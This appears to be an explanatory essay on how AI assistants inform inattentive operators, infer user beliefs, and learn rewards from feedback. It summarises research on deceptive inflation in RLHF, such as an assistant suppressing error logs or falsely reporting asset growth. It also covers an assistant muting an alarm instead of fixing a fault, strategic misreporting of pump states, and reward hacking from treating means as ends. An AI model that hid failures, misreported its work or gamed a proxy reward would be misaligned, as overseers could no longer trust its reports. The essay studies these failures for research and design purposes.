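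Now let the pump's flow be too low (−1), right (0) or too high (1), each equally likely. The operator turns a dial to any setting between −1 and 1, and the best setting matches the flow. Let κ be 0.6.

If the assistant reports the flow exactly, the beliefs after "right" and "high" are √2 apart. Multiplying by √0.6 gives 1.095, which is more than the difference of 1 between the two dial settings, so the operator doesn't bother to tell these messages apart. The same is true of "right" and "low". The beliefs after "low" and "high" are also √2 apart, but their dial settings differ by 2, which is more than 1.095, so telling them apart is worth the effort.

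The operator therefore learns only which way to turn the dial. They set it to −2/3 when the flow is low and to 2/3 when it is high. When the flow is right, they choose either setting with equal probability because their reading is blurred. The squared error is 1/9 when the flow is low or high and 4/9 when it is right, which averages 2/9, or 0.222.

The assistant can do better by reporting 6.7 percent of the low and high cases as "right". An operator who reads "right" then thinks there is an 88 percent chance that it is true and a 6 percent chance each of low and high, so they still set the dial to 0. But the distance between the beliefs after "right" and "high" falls from 1.414 to 1.291, and multiplying that by √0.6 gives exactly 1. The operator is therefore just willing to tell all three messages apart. Rounding up to 7 percent would make them strictly prefer to do so. The dial is now wrong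 only in the 6.7 percent of low and high cases reported as "right", so the expected squared error is 2/3 × 0.067, or 0.045.

| What the assistant offers | Squared error | Attention cost | Operator's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reports, free to skip | 0.222 | 0.133 | 0.356 |
| 6.7 percent of low and high cases reported as right | 0.045 | 0.351 | 0.396 |
| Exact reports that the operator must read in full | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

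Withholding gets the operator to put another 0.218 into attention. This cuts the error by 0.178, or four-fifths, but leaves the operator worse off overall.

Leaving the user's effort out of a reward can therefore lead to withholding as well as flooding. Like a belief-matching assistant, the sender in this model doesn't count the effort, but it accounts for the user skipping things, so it removes the option the user would have preferred. If it counted the effort in full, it would disclose everything, since the user would then be minimising the sender's loss. With these numbers, though, it would still prefer the 6.7 percent policy to exact reports until it gave attention about 82 percent of the weight the operator does.

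Whether the withholding is wrong depends on whose losses matter. The pump's owner might reasonably want an attentive operator, just as a patient wants an attentive doctor. But a designer who says the assistant saves the operator effort should notice that this policy makes more work for the operator.

The example also shows why a user who can skip freely is never worse off, by their own measure, when an assistant offers more. They can ignore the addition. This argument assumes that skipping takes no time or effort, so it doesn't apply to a spoken alarm or a dialog box that blocks the screen. An operator who has to process every exact report has a total of 0.400, the highest in the table. Vista's charge for review time suits messages that the user must read.

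Skipping messages can also take effort when the user has to look at each one to find out whether it deserves attention. *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2017) models a consumer who receives short cues from firms competing for her attention, and for whom reading each cue takes effort. At first, more firms give her more to choose from. As sending cues gets cheaper, firms with less attractive offers join in, and she has to read more cues to find a good offer. Eventually she stops reading and picks offers at random, which leaves her worse off than when there were fewer firms. A long list of notifications from an assistant could have the same effect if the useful ones look like the others.

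### From downplaying to exaggerating

Lipnowski and colleagues call the policy in the pump example *downplaying*, because the sender reports some extreme states as the middle one. As attention takes more effort, the sender has to downplay more often to keep the user reading, and at some point it does better by *exaggerating*, or reporting the middle state as an extreme one. With three equally likely states, the best policy changes as follows.

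| Price of attention κ | Best policy | Squared error | Error with exact reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | Report every state exactly | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.857 | Report some low and high cases as right | Rises from 0 to 0.167 | 0.222 |
| 0.857 to 1.5 | Report every right case as high (or every one as low) | 0.167 | 0.222 |
| 1.5 to 2 | Report some right cases as high and the others as low | Rises from 0.167 to 0.222 | 0.222 |
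| Above 2 | Nothing helps, because the operator reads nothing | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The switch at 0.857 comes from a tradeoff between rare large mistakes and frequent small ones. At that value, the assistant would have to report a quarter of the low and high cases as right. The operator would then be off by 1 in one case out of six, for an average squared error of 1/6.

If the assistant instead reports every right case as high, an operator who reads "high" thinks the flow is equally likely to be right or high and sets the dial to 1/2. The dial is then off by 1/2 in two cases out of three, so the average squared error is again 1/6. At higher values of κ, downplaying would require even more of the large mistakes, while the average squared error from exaggerating stays the same until κ reaches 1.5.

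When κ is above 1.5, even "low" and "high" are no longer worth telling apart under this policy, so the assistant has to make the two messages less different by reporting some of the right cases as low. When κ reaches 2, it splits those cases equally between the two messages. The operator would have chosen the same blurred reading themselves, so there is no longer anything to gain by withholding.

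The operator knows the policy and draws the correct conclusion from each message, so the messages aren't misleading, even if they sound dishonest. The assistant could say "not low" instead of "high" without changing the mathematics. The exaggerated tilt indicator in the lander game, by contrast, depended on the player not correcting for the exaggeration. An assistant that used plain words such as "right" and "high" with an operator who hadn't studied its policy would mislead them. It would also lose the guarantee that its policy is best, because the operator would interpret the messages differently from the operator in the model.

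### When the message is hard to decipher

In Lipnowski and colleagues' model, learning about the state takes effort, which suits a user working through available data. *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Bloedel and Segal, 2021) assumes instead that the user's effort goes into working out what the sender's message was. This effort lowers the user's payoff in proportion to the mutual information between the message and what the user perceives. The user then chooses between two actions, and the state determines which is better and by how much.

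Even when the sender and the user want the same decisions, full disclosure is generally not the best policy. The sender should give full details when the choice matters little and a simple recommendation when it matters more. Bloedel's *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* explains that grouping states together gets the user to pay closer attention when the stakes are moderate.

Suppose the operator has to choose between two settings, each of which is right half the time. The wrong one causes a loss of 3 on half the days and 5 on the other half. We measure these losses in units where taking in one nat of information (about 1.44 bits) is as bad for the operator as a loss of 1. With this kind of penalty on information, an operator who judges from the message that the stakes are x makes the wrong choice with probability 1/(1 + eˣ).

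If the assistant reports the stakes along with the right setting, the operator errs 4.7 percent of the time when the stakes are 3 and 0.7 percent when they are 5, for an average loss of 0.088. If it reports only the right setting, the operator treats every day as if the stakes were 4 and errs 1.8 percent of the time, which reduces the average loss to 0.072. The operator then reads a little less carefully when the stakes are 5, but much more carefully when they are 3.

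If attention takes twice as much effort, the result reverses, and the detailed message gives the lower average loss (0.463 compared with 0.477). The operator now makes many mistakes at both levels, so knowing when to concentrate is more useful. This fits Bloedel and Segal's finding that the best disclosure tends to become more informative as attention takes more effort. In the flow example, however, raising κ from 0.5 to 0.857 made the best disclosure less informative. A designer therefore can't assume that busier users should get less detail, and has to know whether the user struggles to understand the messages or to analyse the data behind them.

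Withholding information also stops being useful if the user has a fixed amount of attention, rather than attention they can increase with effort. Bloedel and Segal (2019) point out in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* that full disclosure is always best with such a user. The sender can't get them to concentrate harder, so the best it can do is offer the widest choice of things to attend to. This assumption may fit an operator in an emergency better than one on a quiet shift.

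A sender who wants something other than a good decision may benefit from making messages harder to process. Bloedel and Segal find that a seller who profits from every purchase does best with detailed messages that distract the buyer and lead to mistakes. In Persson's model, a firm that has to disclose an unattractive feature hides it among irrelevant ones. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) reports laboratory evidence that senders make disclosures complex to hide unfavorable information. A user who finds an assistant's reports long and tiring can't easily tell whether the designer overlooked the effort of reading them or planned to exploit it.

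### Do people ignore the right things?

The theory assumes that users choose well what to skip, but experiments give several reasons to doubt this. Samantha Kleinberg and Jessecae Marsh gave people simple causal models, which show what influences what, for decisions such as how to manage body weight, buy a house or choose a college. People could use these models, but according to Medical Xpress (2023), a small amount of detail beyond what the decision required made even a very simple model almost useless. People who chose well what to skip would have ignored the extra detail and decided as well as before.

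Guan (2024), in *Experimental Studies on Information Economics*, separates choosing information from using it. In one experiment, 100 people guessed whether a randomly drawn object was a triangle or a circle. Before guessing, they chose between two pairs of information sources. The pairs had one source in common, so the right choice depended on which of the other two sources added more to it. People chose the more valuable pair only 56 percent of the time, barely better than chance. When Guan merged each pair into a single source with the same content, the figure rose to 77 percent.

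Most people seem to have left the shared source out of the comparison and chosen whichever of the other two was better on its own. Even those who made perfect use of every pair did this. At the pump, an operator who already watches the flow gauge might open a second display that mostly repeats it, and skip a weaker reading that would have added new information. An assistant could help by combining the readings itself. This is better than withholding readings, since it loses no information and saves the operator work.

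In another experiment, Guan, Ryan Oprea and Sevgi Yuksel tested whether people mind being offered more information than they can use. The computer drew one of ten balls, six blue and four red, and people guessed its colour after learning which group of balls it came from. If blue balls outnumber red ones in every group, knowing the group changes the odds but never the best guess. People ranked sixteen ways of grouping the balls and stated how much they would pay for each.

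About two-thirds of participants disliked information that couldn't improve their guesses, and some gave up useful information to avoid it. About a quarter seemed to like it. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the dislike, because people made the best possible guess 98 percent of the time. The dislike was just as strong when they had already decided how to respond to every possible signal. The researchers attribute it to the extra effort of evaluating richer information, and people did spend longer on such information.

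This complicates the claim that offering more never hurts. People in the experiment could have ignored the groups and guessed blue, but many still preferred not to have them. If users have to evaluate an option before they can dismiss it, offering it burdens them, as in Persson's model. The experiment used an abstract task with no entertaining or worrying content, so it provides little evidence about how people react to news about their own equipment.

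Other people take in too much information. When Szkup and Trevino (2026) let people choose how precise their information would be, the choices clustered around the level the theory predicts and a higher one. An assistant designed for optimally inattentive users would misjudge the people who chose the higher level.

Overconfidence has the opposite effect. Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2025) found that people respond less to new information when they overestimate how accurate their beliefs are, and also when the information has a higher price. The response to price supports the basic idea of rational inattention, but the effect of overconfidence means that someone can skip a message for a bad reason. An operator who is too sure that the valve works will think a report about it isn't worth reading, and to the assistant may look exactly like an operator who is well informed and busy.

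### A policy the user can count on

The sender's commitment matters as much as the user's judgement. In the flow example, the operator reads everything because they know the assistant will report some low and high cases as right. Once they do, the assistant could avoid the remaining mistakes by reporting those cases exactly. But an operator who expected this would go back to blurring the messages, and the error would return to 0.222.

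Bloedel and Segal find a similar problem in their model. Even though the sender and the user want the same decision, a sender who can't commit wants to exaggerate the stakes so that the user will concentrate. The user learns to discount the sender's claims, so the sender can convey at most which action is better.

A trained assistant with a fixed policy has a kind of commitment, provided that users have enough experience to learn what its messages mean. An assistant that keeps learning from each message's result lacks this commitment and would tend to drift towards exact reports, because they score better as long as the user's reading habits stay the same. By the time those habits changed, the policy that had held the user's attention would be gone.

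Holding details back to attract attention can also help some readers while leaving others less informed. *The Attention–Information Tradeoff* (Serra-Garcia) describes an experiment in which freelance professionals wrote about scientific findings, some with an incentive to attract attention. Those writers passed on much less information, though what they wrote was no less accurate. Readers who were interested enough to ask for more ended up knowing more, but the majority didn't ask, and they knew less and held more biased beliefs. The experiment doesn't test the theory directly, because these writers had an incentive to be noticed, whereas the sender in the theory wants good decisions. Still, it suggests that average attention is a poor measure of whether withholding has worked.

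### Getting the price of attention wrong

The sender also has to know κ, and people differ in how hard they find it to process information. *Attention and Selection Effects* (Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart, 2018) shows theoretically that people who find it harder make decisions on worse information. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) analyses a sender whose audience has private information and must make an effort to access the sender's message. But Lipnowski and colleagues' policy assumes a single known κ, and a small error in that value can make the outcome much worse.

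Suppose the assistant uses the policy designed for κ = 0.6 with an operator whose κ is 0.61. "Right" and "high" now narrowly fail the test, so the operator goes back to learning only which way to turn the dial. Because the assistant has also misreported some cases, the operator sets the dial to about 0.62 in either direction, instead of the 0.67 they would have chosen with exact reports. The squared error rises from 0.045 to 0.280, which is worse than the 0.222 they would have had if the assistant had withheld nothing.

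Guessing κ too high is much safer than guessing it too low. A policy designed for κ = 0.7 reports about 14 percent of the low and high cases as right, and gives a squared error of 0.09 for any operator whose κ is 0.7 or less. A designer who uses such a policy should therefore withhold somewhat more than their best estimate of κ suggests. For most assistants, exact reports that are easy to skip seem the better choice, because they don't require knowing κ and they leave users no worse off by the users' own measure.

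## Inferring what the user believes

An assistant needs an estimate of what its user believes, though it can manage without knowing how much effort the user will put into reading. It usually has to infer those beliefs from the user's actions, which also depend on what the user wants.

### One walk, two explanations

Suppose the pump operator crosses the yard to the pump house every evening, even though a corridor is open and would be quicker. The operator might dislike the corridor, perhaps because it's noisy, or might wrongly think it is closed.

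Bayes' rule shows how little the walk reveals. If g is what a person wants, b is what they believe and a is what they do, then

$$P(g,b\mid a)\ \propto\ P(g,b)\,P(a\mid g,b)$$

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) extends this to a series of actions during which the beliefs change. Suppose the assistant considers the two explanations equally likely, and each kind of operator crosses the yard on 90 percent of evenings. After one crossing, each explanation has a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so each still has a probability of 50 percent. The probabilities would be the same after a hundred crossings, because each crossing multiplies both weights by the same number.

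The assistant then sends one message telling the operator that the corridor is open. An operator who dislikes the corridor still crosses the yard 90 percent of the time, but one who thought it was closed now does so only 10 percent of the time. If the operator takes the corridor that evening, the probability that they were mistaken rises to 90 percent, and if they cross the yard, the probability that they dislike the corridor rises to 90 percent.

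The answer is less clear if the operator might not have read the message. If there is a 20 percent chance of that, another crossing raises the probability that the operator dislikes the corridor to only 78 percent. Further crossings cannot raise it above about 83 percent, because a mistaken operator who missed the message behaves exactly like one who dislikes the corridor.

Many systems don't account for false beliefs. In *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives*, Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020) infer what users want from session logs and then change the system to suit them. They assume that users choose nearly as well as possible given how the system really works, and that users who carry on are getting something they value. Under these assumptions, a user who never opens a menu because they don't know what is in it would appear not to want its contents, and a user who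 is lost would appear satisfied for as long as they kept clicking.

Because there are two unknowns, researchers usually make progress by fixing one of them.

### Mistaken ideas about the controls

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, fixed what the user wants. They gave people tasks with known rewards and looked for a false idea of the controls that would make their actions sensible. Their model of the user is

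$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}},\qquad Q(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim T}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

Q is how good the user expects action a to be in state s, including everything that follows. R is the reward for the step, V is the value of the state it leads to, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. T is the user's belief about where each action leads. Inverse reinforcement learning normally uses the true dynamics for T and solves for R, whereas Reddy and colleagues used the known R and solved for T.

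A single task isn't enough to infer what a user believes. Suppose a player presses the left key when the target is on the right. The player may think the keys are reversed, or may think that every key leads to the target. A second task with the target on the left helps distinguish these beliefs, because a player who thinks the keys are reversed would press the right key, while one who thinks every key works could press any of them. In their study with people, the researchers used Lunar Lander with nine landing sites and treated each site as a separate task.

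In simulation, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of users with false beliefs about the controls. It succeeded after the program had learned those beliefs from other tasks. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, as one would expect from the corridor example.

Twelve people then played the game with and without help. The program had learned a version of the physics that better explained their unassisted play, and in this version the game ran more slowly than it really did. When a player fired a thruster, the assistant worked out which next state the player expected and took the action that came closest to producing it, without correcting the player's false belief.

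Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 (p < .01), while their agreement that their actions were carried out barely changed (4.83 and 5.50). They also switched between thrusters faster, making 84 actions a minute instead of 18.

This is good evidence that the help worked, but weaker evidence that the program had found the players' real beliefs. The craft flew 30 percent slower with the assistant, which would help anyone with slow reactions, whatever they thought about gravity. Players also felt they understood the physics better with help (6.00 compared with 4.58), although the assistant had hidden the real physics from them. Without the assistant, they might do no better than before.

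### False beliefs in feedback

People can also teach a program by judging its plans. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the program learns a reward from these judgements and then trains on it. If the people judging a plan are wrong about the world, the program may learn their mistakes as if they were preferences.

Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether false beliefs change feedback. They asked 211 people, mostly students, to help a character called Elfie plan routes to a cookie across grids with holes in them. The goal stayed the same. Participants saw either grass or ice, and then read either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. They never saw Elfie walk, so they couldn't find out which was true.

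On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the risk of slipping on a route beside the holes. They then gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a better shape, and placing obstacles to make Elfie replan. The researchers measured how close the resulting routes were to the best ones for slippery ground.

On grass, people who had read that the ground was stable rated the risk 1.33 standard deviations lower than those who had read that it was slippery. Among people who had read the same instruction, each extra standard deviation of rated risk went with feedback that was 0.45 standard deviations more cautious. The product of the two, 0.59, is the part of the instruction's effect that passed through the rated belief (95 percent interval 0.29 to 0.92). On ice, it was 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55). The researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback,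 so asking for corrections instead of comparisons probably wouldn't solve the problem.

The rated belief explains about 55 percent of the instruction's total effect on grass and a third on ice. Some people may have done what they thought the text called for, though a five-point rating of one route is also a crude measure of belief. The researchers assigned the instructions at random but not the beliefs, so the link from belief to feedback is less certain than the effect of the instructions. They also didn't train a program on the feedback, so the study doesn't show how far a learned reward would go wrong.

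A program that assumed everyone knew the ground was stable would have to conclude that people took detours because they liked longer routes. Watching the program cross the ground might correct people who thought it was unstable, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that cautious users may never let the program try.

False beliefs about the program itself can do similar damage. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A judge who thinks the car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road, and if the trained car drives less than perfectly, it may go over the edge. A judge who underestimates the car prefers the inland road, so a car that could drive the cliff road safely takes the longer route unnecessarily.

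Dandekar and colleagues therefore model preferences as depending on how the judge expects the program to act afterwards, not on how a perfect program would act. In an experiment, changing people's beliefs about a program's abilities changed the preferences they gave. In simulations, training usually worked best when the judge's beliefs were close to an ideal that reflects what the program can learn to do.

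### Tracking what the user has forgotten

Users can forget what they once knew. *More Than Irrational* tests this with simulated users in a T-shaped maze. The user looks at an object in a room at the bottom, then walks up and turns towards the matching object at the top. At every step, the user forgets each stored sighting with probability θ. The assistant knows the goal and the maze, but not θ or what the user still remembers.

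Different values of θ lead to recognisably different behaviour. A user with perfect memory (θ = 0) looks once and leaves. At θ = 0.4, the user still remembers a sighting after three steps only 0.6³ ≈ 22 percent of the time, so it makes sense to stay for more looks. At 0.7, the user sets off, forgets and goes back to check. At 1, looking is pointless, so the user guesses.

The assistant keeps many guesses about θ, and for each one it simulates several versions of what the user might remember. It gives more weight to guesses that made the user's latest action likely. In one run with θ = 0.4, it took a while to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because both can produce similar actions. Its error, averaged over all simulated users, had fallen by 90 percent after 45 steps and was 0.0087 after 100.

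A reminder reduces the assistant's reward slightly, and a suggested action reduces it more. The assistant learned to leave users alone when θ was 0.3 or less, and to give many more reminders and suggestions between 0.4 and 0.8. From 0.9 upwards it relied more on suggestions, since the user would probably forget a reminder at once. This division seems sensible. However, the simulated users always believed a reminder, followed a suggestion only when they were uncertain, and forgot exactly as the assistant assumed. Real users might distrust a reminder or misremember an object as a different one, so the small errors with simulated users don't show how well the method would cope with real ones.

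### Means and ends

A choice can mislead an assistant even if the user's beliefs are all correct. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and chose them to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream.

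The mistake comes from a common way of learning rewards, in which people compare short clips of behaviour and the program assumes they judge each clip only by the total reward within it. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. They may prefer a clip that ends with a character at the top of a ladder because the key to the next level is nearby. The program then learns that the top of the ladder is good in itself. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent trained this way on the game Montezuma's Revenge, which stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

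They proved that if people compare single steps and fully account for the future, the learned reward equals the long-run value of each state plus a constant. They also showed that a much smaller mixture can do serious harm. In their example, an agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state worth −1, reaches a goal worth M and returns to the start. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

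Suppose M is 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1, a cycle earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

This kind of failure requires a goal the agent can rarely reach and a stepping stone it can visit repeatedly. Marklund and colleagues proved the result for their example and expect it to hold more widely, but they haven't tested how often it occurs in practice. The pump fits the description fairly well, because faults are rare and an operator's accurate belief about the valve is a stepping stone to preventing damage. If we reward accurate beliefs, we treat that stepping stone as the goal, and an assistant can collect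 the reward repeatedly during a shift with no faults.

In the corridor example, the message also helps to show whether the operator crosses the yard as a means or as an end. An operator who crosses it only to reach the pump house will change route on learning that the corridor is open, while one who enjoys the fresh air will keep crossing it.

### What the user expects the assistant to do

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) defines reward misspecification in terms of the user's beliefs. In this account, the user has expectations about which states the assistant should reach or avoid, and writes a reward that would produce this behaviour if the assistant and the world worked as the user thinks. The reward is misspecified if the assistant's best policy in the real world can violate any of those expectations.

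Suppose the operator rewards an assistant for keeping the pump's alarm quiet, believing that the alarm stops only when someone clears the fault. The reward would be right if that belief were true. But the assistant can also mute the alarm, so the reward leads it to silence the alarm and leave the pump broken.

Sometimes no reward can satisfy both models. In an example from Mechergui and Sreedharan, a supervisor has confused two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. Rewards in their setup attach to actions, so the supervisor can only reward pressing a switch, and will reward the wrong one. A reward that made the robot press the right switch would look wrong to the supervisor. (Rewarding the safe state itself would get round this particular mistake.)

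Their algorithm works back from the stated reward to the expectations behind it:

1. It finds the states that every optimal policy reaches in the user's model. Any state the user wants the assistant to reach must be among them.
2. It finds the states that no optimal policy reaches in the user's model. Any state the user wants it to avoid must be among these.
3. It looks for a policy that reaches all of the first group and avoids all of the second in the real world. If there is one, the assistant follows it without asking anything.
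4. Otherwise, it asks the user about a state that stands in the way, such as whether it really has to avoid that state, and tries again with the answer.

For the alarm, "fault cleared" belongs to the first group and "fault present but alarm muted" to the second. The assistant would clear the fault without muting the alarm. If the repair required muting the alarm, it would ask first.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world. It asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the grid, and took less than five minutes even on the largest. A rival method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as evidence about a single true reward, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The new method violated none, but the comparison favours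 it because the simplified method couldn't ask questions.

The tests also skipped the hardest part, because the algorithm received the user's model of the world in advance and a program that knew the right answers played the user. A real user's answers can reflect the same confusion as their actions. An operator who says the assistant has to avoid the corridor might dislike the corridor or think it is closed, and the algorithm would rule it out permanently either way.

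### Stopping to ask

An assistant could ask the user directly what they believe. Researchers who study *situation awareness*, or how well pilots and other operators know what is going on around them, have asked such questions for decades. In a method Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s, the experimenter freezes a simulation at unexpected moments, blanks the displays and asks questions such as how high the aircraft is or what will happen next. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulator's record.

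A user's statement about the system gives the assistant a measure of belief that doesn't depend on what the user wants, which actions can't provide. Once the assistant knows what the user believes, it can also infer more about their preferences from later actions. For example, an operator who has just said that the corridor is open and then crosses the yard probably dislikes the corridor.

A real pump can't be paused while the operator answers questions, as a simulator can. If the valve is stuck, a question that takes a minute to answer adds 5 to the penalty for the shutdown, as much as the message that would have solved the problem. The assistant should therefore ask in quiet periods or in training. However, the operator's beliefs may change before a fault occurs, and a question about the valve may prompt the operator to check it.

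Answers can also be too coarse. An operator who says the valve is working might put the chance of a stuck valve anywhere from 0 to 50 percent, but the decision to shut down depends on whether that chance is above 30 percent. Asking for a percentage would help, if people can give one that matches how they act. Blanking the screen is also a problem because it tests what operators remember, and some may sensibly look up a reading when they need it instead of memorizing it. The questions also cover only what the designer thought to ask about.

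### Correcting a belief the user doesn't hold

A wrong user model can make an assistant correct mistakes the user hasn't made. If the lander assistant wrongly inferred that a player was mixing up the left and right thrusters, it would swap them, and the craft would go left whenever the player correctly steered right.

Wrong messages do less harm at first, but an assistant may keep sending them. Suppose the operator knows that the corridor is open but dislikes it, and the assistant's user model doesn't allow for dislike. When the operator crosses the yard, the assistant infers that they see only a 10 percent chance that the corridor is open. It calculates a gap of 3.32 bits when there is no gap. It sends a message and expects the operator to take the corridor. When the operator crosses the yard again, the assistant can only conclude that they missed the message or didn't believe it, so it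 sends another.

Under Steyvers and Mayer's attention rule, five of these messages would reduce the expected value of a later report about the stuck valve from 70 to about 12, even if the operator started out fully attentive. An assistant that had considered dislike as a possible explanation would have given it a probability of 90 percent after the first message, and could have stopped sending messages then.

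## Learning from users who see only part of what happened

A designer can ask users to rate the result instead of estimating what they believe. The pump operator could score the assistant at the end of every shift, and the assistant would learn to do whatever earns high scores. But the operator's score depends on what they believe happened. If the assistant mutes an alarm and the operator never learns of the fault, the shift seems quiet and the operator gives a high score.

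Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does in this situation. In their model, the assistant sees the full system state, while the user sees only observations, such as a log. The user compares two attempts at a task and tends to prefer the one that looks better. How good an attempt looks depends on the user's belief:

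$$G_{\text{obs}}(o)=\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s)$$

The true value of an attempt to the user is G(s), where s is everything that happened during it. A user who sees only the observations o gives each possible s a probability B(s|o), so the attempt's apparent value is the average of G(s) weighted by these probabilities. Standard RLHF assumes that the user saw everything, so it treats this apparent value as the true one. If each state always produces the same observation and the program has unlimited comparisons to learn from, RLHF selects the policy with the highest average apparent value.

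An attempt has an *overestimation error* if it looks better to the user than it was and an *underestimation error* if it looks worse. Lang and colleagues average each error over everything a policy does, then compare the policy with a reference policy, which here is the one that is truly best for the user.

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its average apparent value are both higher than the reference policy's.
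- A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its average true value are both lower than the reference policy's.

They proved that if RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly best, and the best policy doesn't look best, the selected policy must show at least one of these failures. A policy's apparent value equals its true value plus its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. Since the selected policy looks better than the best one but is actually worse, it must have a higher overestimation error, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower underestimation error, which is overjustification. Both failures can occur without any intent on the assistant's part.

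### What a silent log can mean

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software and the user sees only the log. Installing a driver is worth 1. The assistant can then try to install a second package, which adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. Suppose it works half the time. The assistant can also suppress error messages, so that the log doesn't show a failure. The user dislikes hidden failures slightly more than visible ones, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5.

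If only the driver appears in the log, the assistant may have stopped there or may have hidden a failure. Suppose the user thinks these are equally likely.

| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries the package and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the package and suppresses errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the last policy, an example of deceptive inflation with an average overestimation error of 1.5. Although this user is already fairly suspicious, they still rate a silent log above a reported failure (−2 compared with −4). RLHF stops favoring error suppression only when the user assigns a hidden failure a probability above 5/6, or about 83 percent.

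Overjustification occurs in a second example, where the log shows only failures by default. The second package is now worth 5 if it works and −1 if it fails, again with even odds. The assistant can turn on a detailed log that also shows successes, but reading it annoys the user, which reduces the value of a success by 1. A user who sees no message about the package thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it installed without a message and a 90 percent chance that the assistant never tried to install it. The values below are relative to actually stopping after the first package.

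| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the first package | 0 | 0.5 |
| Installs the second with the normal log | 2 | −0.25 |
| Installs the second with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The assistant learns to use the detailed log, giving up 0.5 of real value to cut the underestimation error from 2.25 to zero. The true reward already includes the user's annoyance, so adding a penalty for reading doesn't prevent this failure. Lang and colleagues compare the assistant to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

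A more trusting user doesn't solve the problem. If the user assigns a probability above 30 percent to a silent success, the assistant learns to stop after the first package and let the user assume it installed the second. At 90 percent, doing nothing looks worth 4.5.

These results assume that the user's beliefs don't adjust to the assistant's policy. If the user knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, average apparent value would equal average true value. In the first example, such a user would know that the assistant always tries the package, and would be certain from a silent log that it had failed. Real users may learn some of this from experience. But the model leaves out assistants that describe their own work, which have more ways to create a false impression. Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the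 assets are growing.

### When the true reward is recoverable

If the program knows exactly what the user believes after seeing each log, it can look for the true values that would explain the user's choices. Lang and colleagues proved that these choices determine the value of every attempt, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best, unless some change to the rewards would cancel out under every belief the user can form.

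In the second example, no such change exists. The user's other choices reveal the value of stopping, and the user rates a log that doesn't mention the second package 0.5 higher than stopping. Since the user thinks a silent success has a 10 percent chance, the program can divide 0.5 by 0.1 to find that a success is worth 5.

In the first example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so only the average value of these two kinds of success can be learned from the user's choices. If the user thinks they are equally likely, a value of 10 for each leads to the same choices as a value of 30 with errors suppressed and −10 without. A program that inferred the second pair of values would suppress errors even with a perfect model of the user's beliefs.

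Lang and colleagues tested this approach on four versions of the two examples, with a simulated user whose beliefs the program knew. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them. The corrected method failed in the first example above and found the best policy in the other three versions, but Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because the user's choices didn't fully determine the reward.

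With real people, the program would have to estimate their beliefs. Small errors do little harm if the reward is recoverable. For example, assuming 12 percent instead of 10 in the second example gives a value of about 4.2 instead of 5. But nobody forms a belief about every detail behind a log of several thousand lines, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what users expect about the features they care about. A designer could also pay some evaluators to inspect everything and combine their judgements with cheaper ones. Letting users question the assistant about what happened would help too, but its answers would have to reflect the information the assistant has, and Lang and colleagues describe ensuring this as an unsolved problem.

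### Hiding information to help the user

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study assistants that share the user's true reward, in games where both players may see only part of the state. In one example, a software installation works half the time, and logging is off by default. The user then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the user doesn't run it. With a log, the user runs it only after a successful installation, which gives an expected value of 0.5. The assistant therefore turns logging on, even though this will reveal its failures.

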